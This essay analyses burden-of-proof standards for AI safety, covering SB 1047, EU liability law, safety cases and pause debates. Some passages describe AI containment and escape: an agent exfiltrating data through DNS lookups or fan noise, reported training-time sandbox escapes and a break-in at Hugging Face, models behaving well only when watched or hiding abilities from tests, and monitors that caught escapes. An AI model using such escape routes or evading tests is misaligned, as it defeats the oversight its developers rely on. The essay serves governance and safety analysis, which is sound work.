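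Waiting for better evidence is also a decision. A later analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning that early measures might prove unnecessary, but delay could make the risk impossible to reduce. A legislature can use the formula to see what it is assuming about the stakes when it picks a standard, but the formula can't resolve this disagreement.

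### Affirmative safety, and a burden nobody can meet

*Affirmative safety*, by Akash Wasil and co-authors, proposes that developers of high-risk AI bear the burden of persuading regulators that risks stay below set limits. Its illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The formula gives a limit of one in 100,000 if the harm would be about 100,000 times the benefit.

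The suggested limits don't specify a period or a unit, whereas the nuclear figure is a yearly rate for each reactor. If a limit of one in 100,000 applied to each release, and companies made 50 releases a year, the combined risk could reach one in 2,000 a year, or about 1% over two decades. A regulator would have to specify the period and unit before anyone could know whether a developer had complied.

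Developers could use evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. They would also have to show good security, a sound safety culture and plans for emergencies. One proposed test of internal evidence would use models that behave identically in every case the testers show the developer, but some of these models would follow instructions only when their inputs suggest they are being watched. The developer would have to identify those models from their internal workings alone. This would be valuable when good behaviour is hard to interpret because a model can detect that it is being tested.

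Critics object that a burden of proof nobody can meet amounts to a ban. The paper's own account of the science in 2024 partly supports them. It acknowledges that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and that nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model would report its beliefs accurately. A limit of one in 100,000 might therefore have stopped every developer, including one whose model was in fact safe enough.

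The objection is right about the effect of such a law, but it doesn't show that the law would be wrong. If the harm is large enough and the evidence is poor, refusal follows from the formula. Supporters of affirmative safety should then admit that they are proposing a ban until the science improves, and describe the evidence that would end it. Critics have to argue that the standard is too high for the stakes, or that developers could never produce the required evidence even for a safe system.

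### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in California

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill about "critical harms" from AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It covered harms such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Legislators revised the bill's requirements for developers several times.

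| Version | What the bill asked of a developer |
|---|---|
| Spring | To claim an exemption, "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one |
| June 5 | For the exemption, "provide reasonable assurance" that it did not and would not come close; adopt a safety protocol that gave similar assurance |
| Committee version, June | No exemption; adopt a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
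| As passed, August | Take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |

The spring wording of the bill, set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, came closest to demanding certainty. The June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) moved away from that demand by stating that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

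The California Chamber of Commerce called the June version of SB 1047 a catch-22. It argued that, to qualify for an exemption, a developer had to determine before training that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, but could find out only by training it. In its analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the timing was confusing, and it removed the exemption.

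The Chamber overstated the bill's effect when it said that the bill prevented developers from training frontier models altogether. The exemption was optional, and a developer without it could still train a model after adopting a protocol and other safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. Developers could also claim the exemption without first testing a new model if that model would be no more capable than another that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities.

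In July, Anthropic objected that the state could enforce the testing standard before any harm occurred. On August 15 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin gives the sponsors' reason, which is that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. "Reasonable care" is also the usual standard in negligence lawsuits.

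The change moved attention from the model to the developer's conduct. A developer that runs every test a careful company would run has probably taken reasonable care, even if the results are too ambiguous to give assurance that the model is safe. The version that the California Legislature passed listed considerations for judging a developer's care, including how its safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A careless company could therefore have looked better if its competitors were also careless, though the bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive".

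The bill still would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, so being careful would not have excused releasing a clearly dangerous model. But it set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" and did not require an official to approve a release. The state's Attorney General would have had to sue and show that a violation was more likely than not, which is the ordinary civil standard.

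The August amendments also limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, so $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. A court could still order a developer to stop before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amendments had "substantially narrowed" enforcement before harm. This narrowing probably mattered to companies at least as much as the new wording.

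The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". He was right that developers didn't have to persuade an official before releasing a model, but they did have to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of release. Developers thus had something like a burden of production, while the state kept the burden of persuasion.

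Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than on how risky their use was, so the veto is weak evidence about whether "reasonable care" was the right standard.

### Presumed defects in European law

The European Union has changed the burden of proof for cases where somebody has already suffered harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products and counts software as a product. It applies to products first put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from December 9.

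An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But several presumptions can help. Take a patient who says that the AI software in her insulin pump gave her a dangerous dose. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after she has shown that her claim is plausible.
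- She shows that the pump broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury, for example that the pump emptied itself at once in normal use.

She may be unable to do any of this if the fault is somewhere in a neural network. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect, she only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume it. The same applies to the link between the defect and her injury. The directive's reason, quoted in the National Law Review, is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person".

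A rule that lets claimants prove a disputed fact by showing it is likely could help them considerably in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced. It may add less in Ireland, where courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not.

In 2015, the EU's highest court ruled that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even without proof that the particular device was faulty, according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*. Similar reasoning could suit AI, since thousands of customers may use identical copies of a model.

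The manufacturer can rebut any of the presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it released the product and while the product was still under its control. A developer might try this defence if its model had detected the safety tests and behaved well during them, but the developer would bear the burden of proof.

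Under these rules, a company can sell an AI system without showing anyone that it is safe, unless another law forbids it. A presumption helps only after somebody has suffered harm and sued. The directive compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it to recover its own losses from the July breach.

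## How one safety argument can use all three

Under the European directive, the legal argument about a product's safety starts after somebody has been harmed. A safety case is written beforehand. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in dangerous industries have written safety cases for decades. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators of offshore platforms to get a safety case accepted by a regulator.

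AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ties a safety case to a particular training or deployment setting, so a case for running a model in a sealed laboratory wouldn't cover selling it to the public. "Acceptably safe" also allows some risk. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

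A safety case can use all three senses of "prove" without confusing them, because each has a different role. The developer carries the burden of persuading whoever makes the decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the idea that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. In that explanation, the developer deduces some claims from others and supports the rest with evidence.

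### Rushby's division

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, separates two kinds of step in a safety case. Reasoning steps lead from smaller claims to larger ones, and eventually to the top claim that the system is safe enough. Evidential steps support the lowest claims with test results, inspections and records. Rushby wants every reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are, but he doesn't expect this of evidential steps.

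Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because tests found that it could not help with weapons, break into computers or deceive its users. This argument is not deductive, because the model might cause harm in a fourth way. The developer can fix this by adding a side claim that these are the only ways the model could do serious harm. The conclusion then follows, and a reviewer can see that the side claim needs support.

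Deduction also limits how much doubt can build up. If the reasoning is valid, the top claim can be false only if at least one of the lowest claims is false. The chance that the top claim is false is therefore at most the sum of the lowest claims' chances of being false. With ten lowest claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, the top claim has at most a 10% chance of being false. A reasoning step that is merely plausible adds doubt that this sum doesn't include.

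Few real safety cases are this tidy. In some early ones, the sub-claims under a claim only showed how the document was organised and were not meant to entail that claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI also needs other kinds of reasoning, such as statistical inference from samples and analogy with similar systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses a worked example about a company named RobotCorp to demonstrate how to assess a case, but does not expect the example to be logically valid at its stage of development, only to be capable of becoming so.

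Robin Bloomfield and Rushby respond to this difficulty in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They accept that a case will be incomplete while engineers are still developing the system, and that some of its reasoning may not yet be deductive. Whoever writes the case can make such a step formally valid by adding a side claim that amounts to "something missing here", though no evidence supports that claim. In the finished case, they want every reasoning step to be deductive without these placeholders. They think this forces people to argue better and is necessary for a belief to be "indefeasible", meaning that no new information would be likely to overturn it.

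Any argument becomes valid if its author adds the premise "if all this is true, the system is safe", so validity alone is worth little. But somebody must then defend the added premise. Most of the other kinds of reasoning that AI needs can also be used to support the premises at the bottom of the case. For example, a statistician can infer from 3,000 tests without a failure that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, and the rest of the case can use that limit in a deduction.

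*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopts a compromise called natural language deductivism. It requires valid deductive steps but also permits inductive steps, which make a conclusion only probable, if each passes a threshold set in advance. The threshold has to be high if there are many steps. If 20 independent steps each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 36%.

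### An agent confined to one computer

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to repair an old payroll program. The agent will work for three months on a computer without network access, and an engineer will then carry the repaired program away on a memory stick. The company's safety officer will refuse permission unless the team shows that the risk of serious harm is acceptably small. The team breaks this top claim into three smaller claims.

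| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. The access rules permit no outgoing connection. | Mathematical proof |
| 2. The hardware and configuration match the model used in the proof. | Testing and inspection |
| 3. Other routes to serious harm add up to an acceptably small risk. | Judgment, informed by evidence |

The top claim follows deductively. If the first two claims are true, the agent can't reach another computer through the network. If the third is also true, the remaining risk is acceptably small.

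To prove the first claim, the team needs a model of how the computer handles outgoing messages. Suppose the operating system compares each message with a list of rules, starting at the top, and applies the first rule that matches. The agent can't edit the list, which has only two rules:

1. Allow messages addressed to this computer.
2. Block all messages.

The operating system blocks any message the agent sends to another computer, whatever its content or address, because the message doesn't match rule 1 and does match rule 2.

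A proof is more useful for real lists, which can contain thousands of overlapping rules, because people easily miss an exception. For example, an administrator might add a rule above rule 2 that permits DNS lookups, which computers use to turn a website's name into a numerical address. A lookup sends a message to another computer, so the proof would no longer work. An agent could use this exception to send data out by hiding it in the name it looks up.

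The second claim is about a particular machine. Somebody may have left its wireless card switched on, or it may be running last month's list of rules. The team can compare the machine's settings with those in the proof, then try to send messages from inside while watching for them outside. It can also invite attackers to try to break out. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its research systems. If they fail, that is good evidence about the attacks they tried but weaker evidence about other attacks, especially since a model may hold back when it recognises a test.

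Real containment has failed in a similar way. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training exploited a DNS misconfiguration to reach the live internet. If the written rules allowed the lookup, trying to prove the first claim might have exposed the mistake. If the rules were right but the system didn't apply them, the proof would have succeeded, and only checking the second claim could have exposed the problem.

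The third claim is the hardest to support. The agent might hide a flaw in the payroll program, which the engineer would then carry out of the room. It might persuade the engineer to connect a cable. There are also stranger routes. In 2016 Mordechai Guri and colleagues showed that a program on an unconnected computer could send data to a nearby phone by varying the noise of the computer's fans. The team can list the routes it knows, ask outsiders to add to the list and have other programmers inspect the repaired code. No test can show that the list is complete, so the safety officer has to judge whether anything important is likely to be missing.

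The burden of proof therefore matters most for the third claim. If the officer is still unsure about it, the agent doesn't run, even though the team has proved the first claim and nobody has named a route the team overlooked.

### What a theorem is worth when its assumptions are doubtful

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for combining a proof with doubt about what it rests on. Let *X* be the event that the system fails, and *A* the event that the argument for its safety is sound. Then

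P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Here P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of failure if the argument is sound. An expert who calculates a risk usually gives only this number. Decision-makers need P(*X*), which also accounts for the chance that the argument is wrong.

To keep the payroll example simple, suppose the third claim rules out every other route completely, so that failure is impossible if all the assumptions hold. The team thinks there is a 90% chance that they do. If they don't, it puts the chance of failure at 20%. The overall chance of failure is

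0 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

or 2%. A theorem that failure is impossible under certain assumptions is compatible with a one-in-fifty chance of failure.

A better proof would barely reduce the chance of failure. Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the payroll example, the theory is the general account of how computers work, the model describes this computer and the agent's surroundings, and the calculation is the proof. The model can leave out relevant details, such as a wireless card, or be too narrow to include the engineer with the memory stick. Suppose the team is 99% confident in the theory, 91% confident in the model if the theory is right, and 99.9% confident in the proof. Multiplying these gives the original 90%. If a computer check ruled out every error in the proof, the chance of failure would fall from 2% to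 1.98%.

The team would gain more by checking its assumptions. Halving the doubt about them, from 10% to 5%, would halve the risk to 1%. The team could also limit what happens when an assumption fails. A monitor that stopped nine out of ten failures would reduce the 20% to 2%, and the overall risk to 0.2%. OpenAI now uses several layers of protection for this reason, and Business Today reports some evidence that monitoring can work. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face breach through its new monitoring system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The designers already knew about that incident, but they had not seen the September escape beforehand, and the system flagged that breach within 15 minutes.

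Doubt about an argument matters more as the risk limit gets lower. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 scientific papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Suppose a safety case has only a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and such a flaw would bring a 20% chance of failure. The overall risk is then at least one in 5,000, which is 20 times the limit of one in 100,000 that *Affirmative safety* suggested for some catastrophes. Retractions are only a rough guide. A regulator might check a safety case more carefully than a journal checks a paper, but the subject is newer and its authors have more to gain from a favourable answer.

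Uncertainty about an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for moderate estimates, but point out that an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. They add that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 1% chance that both are. Independence is hard to achieve, though. For example, a proof about access rules and an argument based on the agent's activity records would both fail if the agent could alter the rules and the records.

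The 90% and 20% inputs are guesses, so the 2% result is not a measured failure rate. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) notes Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single measurement can express confidence in an assurance case. The formula is more useful for showing where doubt enters and which repairs would reduce it most.

### OpenAI's proposal and Cotra's objection

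OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposed requiring "structured safety documentation" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

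The guidelines place the burden on the team that wants to train the model. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for flaws in the team's argument and writes a dissent, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment.

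In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about the habit of listing risks, which is the problem with the third claim in the payroll example.

By November 18, OpenAI had written that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. It has since proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a set capability threshold. This would put the burden of proof on companies, but OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce it and what role governments would have, so it is unclear whom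 companies would have to persuade.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raised a more basic problem, which also applies to the guidelines OpenAI published three days later. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the July breach. She thinks that talk of verifying safety cases puts "the cart before the horse". Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

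OpenAI, for example, wants to base the thresholds in its industry proposal partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories.

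Cotra's objection is much weaker against a case like the payroll one. The claim "This computer sent no message to another computer between March and May" is precise, and an outsider with the right equipment could check it. Cotra has in mind claims like "This model would not try to escape if it could." According to OpenAI, sandboxing and monitoring matter most during training, and alignment becomes more important as models gain wider access. So as access to a model widens, its safety case depends more on claims that nobody yet knows how to verify.

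Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then try to replicate a safety method on their own models, and independent scientists could judge whether the investigators' conclusions were reasonable. She considers outside audits valuable. Her argument is also compatible with writing safety cases now, since investigators could use an honest draft full of "something missing here" to decide what to study. But such a draft doesn't meet a burden of persuasion, and a company that treated it as permission to continue would have shifted the burden back to its critics.

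### The Nimrod safety case

A finished safety case can also be worthless. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the aircraft with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

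The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. It concluded that competent authors would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As a result, the job became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

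The manufacturer and the ministry rightly had the formal burden of showing that the aircraft was safe, but nobody expected them to fail, so they had little reason to look hard for dangers. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but the new name was among the four it rejected, according to MAA (2014), a presentation by Britain's Military Aviation Authority.

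An AI company that has already paid for the chips and announced a new model has a similar reason to treat the answer as settled. OpenAI's written dissents are a sensible defence because they make someone responsible for looking for errors. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser too, so appointing a critic is not enough. The critic also needs the time, access and expertise to find what the authors missed, and someone with the power to stop the run must be willing to do so.

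## How the meaning shifts in arguments for and against a pause

A safety case has to state each claim and what supports it. People usually argue about a pause in a sentence or two, where a change in the meaning of "prove" is easy to miss. Three common arguments look quite different when written out in numbered steps, with "prove" meaning the same thing throughout.

### Is "until proven safe" a permanent ban?

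Critics of a pause often reason like this:

1. Advocates want AI development to stop until developers prove that AI is safe. ("Prove" means "give evidence that meets a threshold".)
2. Nobody can prove that AI is safe. ("Prove" means "deduce from stated assumptions".)
3. Therefore advocates want a permanent ban.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because most advocates want evidence, not the theorem that nobody can supply. The argument is valid if both premises are about theorems, but then it describes few advocates. Tegmark and Omohundro did ask for theorems, but even Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't want one. The claim that nobody can prove AI safe is also less certain than it sounds, since Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that works for every program.

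The argument is harder to dismiss if both steps are about evidence:

1. Advocates want AI development to stop until developers give evidence of safety that meets a threshold.
2. Nobody yet knows what evidence would meet it.
3. Therefore the rule that advocates want would stop AI development until somebody finds out.

This conclusion concerns what the rule would do, whatever its supporters intend. It also no longer says "permanent".

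People had this argument on the forum LessWrong in April 2023, below a post called *Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023) by Akash Wasil, who later co-wrote *Affirmative safety*. Wasil wrote in the subtitle that companies "should prove that models are safe", but in the text he asked for evidence, which a government or government-approved body would review. He objected to a norm he had noticed among people who test models, under which a model counts as safe if the testers find nothing wrong. Some people had told him that companies should be free to release any model in which ARC Evals (later METR) could find no fault.

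In a post also available on Substack as *Shifting the burden of proof*, Akash argued for shifting the burden because the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity would be far worse than getting safe AI a few years or decades late. He added that tests might never detect every danger, especially if a model had an incentive to hide it, and that AI companies have more money, expertise and access to their models than outside testers do. He compared his proposal to drug approval.

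One reader agreed but wanted to call it a "burden of evidence", having first read the title as a demand for conclusive proof. This reader thought that in practice a developer would report spending a certain amount of effort attacking its model and finding no problems. "Burden of evidence" is a better name, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The developer's report would be weak evidence if the model could recognise the attacks as tests.

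Another commenter wrote, "If you think that AI development should be banned, you should say that." Akash replied that requiring developers to show beyond a reasonable doubt that their models are safe seemed quite different from a ban. The commenter answered that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, or which kinds of model were safe. The commenter said the requirement would make sense if people already understood what makes a model safe and wanted developers to show that they were doing it.

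The commenter wrote about "proof", but the objection is just as strong when applied to "evidence", because Akash's post acknowledges that researchers don't yet have concrete answers about what evidence would show a model to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The post recommends erring on the side of caution until companies develop the tests. A law that only licensed drivers may drive isn't a ban on driving, but it would have the same effect if nobody had worked out how to hold a driving test.

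The objection overstates how much would stop. Akash's post was about evaluating existing models and deferred rules about training, so companies could have kept training and studying models. The evidence is also missing mainly for catastrophic harms, and a staged release can supply it for harms that a developer can observe and correct.

The commenter also predicted that if officials didn't enforce the rule literally, they might accept a six-thousand-page "proof" that only companies with compliance departments could produce, or a proof of something narrow, such as that a model never prints a racial slur. Neither would necessarily make anyone safer. The Nimrod safety case shows that the first danger is real. But some narrow claims do matter for safety, such as that an agent's computer permits no outgoing connection, so officials have options besides a ban or a requirement that doesn't improve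 safety.

In the discussion of *Reframing the burden of proof*, a reader quoted the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who suspected that detecting deception in a model could be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive. If so, a rule that accepted only test results might block a developer whose training method worked. Akash agreed that regulators should also accept evidence about how a developer trained a model. Developers would then have another way to meet the burden, but somebody would still have to show that the training method works.

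A critic who concludes that the ban would be permanent must also assume that nobody will ever produce the evidence. That assumption is plausible for some versions of the demand. Greg Colbourn, commenting on a copy of the post on another forum, wrote that superintelligence would need "100% perfect" alignment with no failure modes, and that the company should have to prove it. No amount of testing can establish a failure rate of zero, so the critic's original argument nearly succeeds against Colbourn. He did allow that if small risks remained, the world could decide democratically whether to accept them, for example by a unanimous vote at the United Nations, but such a vote would not be much easier to get than the proof.

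Advocates who want a prohibition can avoid the dispute over what "prove it is safe" means by asking for a prohibition directly, as Miotti (2026) does in the title of *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

### "There is no proof that AI can be controlled"

In 2024 Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, published *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. His publisher headed its announcement *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*. The opening sentence says that there is no current evidence that AI can be controlled safely, and that nobody should develop it without proof that it can. A newspaper used the other word in its headline, The Independent's *There is no evidence that AI can be controlled, expert says*. The announcement's argument is this:

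1. There is no proof that people can control AI. (This is most obviously true if "proof" means a theorem.)
2. Nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. (This is most reasonable if "proof" means good evidence.)
3. Therefore nobody should develop AI.

If "proof" means a theorem in both steps, the argument would also have ruled out commercial flight. No theorem shows that pilots can control an airliner in every kind of weather, and few people think airlines should have waited for one.

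"AI" also changes meaning. The headline is about AI in general, while much of what Yampolskiy says in the announcement is about superintelligence. People control a chess program perfectly well. With both words held steady, the argument becomes:

1. There is no good evidence that people could control a superintelligence.
2. Nobody should build a superintelligence without good evidence that people could control it.
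3. Therefore nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

This is a much better argument, and some people inside the industry accept part of it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His company makes money from scaling, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem. But his conclusion was about speed, and one can accept it without accepting that nobody should build a superintelligence.

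In July, the AI researcher David Krueger made a similar argument to Fortune (2026) about letting AI systems design their own successors. He called it "insane" to fully hand over the controls if the system "isn't clearly aligned". "Clearly" sets a high standard of evidence but doesn't require a mathematical proof.

Someone who rejects the rebuilt argument could point to evidence that control is possible or argue that not building a superintelligence would be riskier. The objection that no technology comes with a mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

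Yampolskiy also makes a much stronger claim, that no design for a controllable superintelligence exists. If he is right, the word "yet" would be wrong, because no research could supply the missing evidence. His request that researchers first show that the problem can be solved would also have little point.

Yampolskiy argues in the announcement that developers could never predict and fix every problem with a superintelligence, because it could make infinitely many decisions and fail in infinitely many ways. That isn't enough to show that control is impossible, because a single proof can cover infinitely many cases, as the proof about the small motor network did for pairs of inputs. His other reasons are more serious. People might not understand a superintelligence's explanations, and he thinks that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. Both are grounds for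 worry, but neither proves that control is impossible, and the announcement contains no such proof.

Yampolskiy bases his claim that no proof of control exists on an extensive review of the literature. How strongly the lack of a proof suggests that control is impossible depends on how hard people have looked. A century of failed attempts by thousands of capable researchers would be strong evidence that no solution exists. But Yampolskiy himself calls the problem "poorly researched", so it is less surprising that nobody has solved it.

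His practical advice is milder than the headline. He wants policymakers to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI, and suggests trading some capability for some control. He also says AI may never be 100% safe, but that people can make it safer in proportion to their efforts. The advice is sensible but doesn't fit a rule against developing any AI without proof of control. If partial safety is worth having, someone has to decide how much is enough, and for which systems.

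### "Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous"

Opponents of a pause can make the same mistake in reverse:

1. Nobody has proved that advanced AI is dangerous. ("Proved" means "shown with certainty".)
2. Governments should halt a technology only if somebody has proved it dangerous. ("Proved" means "given good evidence".)
3. Therefore governments should not halt AI development.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, comes close to this position. According to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), a short summary of a long interview, he thinks a handful of large laboratories exaggerate the risks to get governments to pass rules that protect the laboratories from competitors. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar attributed a similar view to David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, in a September broadcast on the Minnesota public television station TPT.

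Ng and Sacks dispute the quality of the evidence. A warning is weaker evidence if the person giving it gains from being believed, and a large AI company might well gain from rules that small ones can't afford to follow. Ramkumar pointed out that the man whose warning had prompted the discussion had left Anthropic, so he did not stand to gain from such rules. The evidence also includes incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, which happened whatever OpenAI's motives were for writing about it.

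*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a better case against a pause than the one about motives. It argues that counting experts who share the same human biases is a poor substitute for evidence. It recommends dismissing long-range forecasts in which the forecasters themselves have little confidence, and paying attention to harms that people can already observe.

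Some forecasts of extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* cites a 2023 survey in which different wording changed people's estimates of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. The harms of a pause, such as delayed medicines and lost income, are easier to foresee. On this view, people who want a pause should first show that the danger is real, and estimates that depend on a question's wording don't show that.

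This is a reasonable objection to relying on forecasts, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. If rewording a question can change the answer 750,000-fold, the low answers are as untrustworthy as the high ones. The argument is also incomplete without a threshold for when to act. Governments regularly act on uncertain dangers. For example, a coastal town may evacuate when forecasters give a hurricane a one-in-three chance of hitting it. By the threshold formula, even a small chance of disaster can justify refusing a release if the harm would be large. Opponents of a pause therefore have to argue that the chance or the harm is too small to justify one, or that a pause would itself do serious harm.

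Opponents of a pause might add that people have used AI for years without a catastrophe, and that this should count as evidence of safety. How much it counts depends on how likely those years of use were to reveal a danger if one existed. A parent looking for a child can rule out a small room by looking inside, but learns almost nothing from glancing into a forest.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A test would reveal the ability with probability *s* if the model has it, and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability of

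0.1(1 − *s*)/(1 − 0.1*s*)

If the test would catch the ability nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has it from 10% to about 1%. If the test would catch it only one time in five, the probability falls to about 8%. If the model recognises every test and hides the ability, the test cannot catch it and the probability stays at 10%.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the absence of disasters caused by one is not evidence of either safety or danger. The record so far is more informative about lesser dangers, such as agents escaping from a test, because those could already have happened. Several such incidents have occurred, which is some evidence of danger but far from proof of a coming catastrophe.

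It also matters whether an opponent of a pause claims that AI is safe or only that the case for a halt is too weak. A textbook chapter, *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a product or practice is safe. Someone who makes only the second claim hasn't said that AI is safe. That rule is for debates, though, and a legislature would still have to decide what happens when neither side has persuaded it.

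### What would end a pause?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the two best-known open letters on the subject. Neither letter asks for proof, though people often remember them as doing so.

The first, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It didn't require a finding of safety before training resumed. More generally, it said that people should develop powerful AI only once "we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. This confidence had to be "well justified" and to increase with the size of the possible effects. That is an evidentiary standard, and making it stricter for larger effects is consistent with the threshold formula. But the letter didn't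 specify who "we" were or how to measure their confidence.

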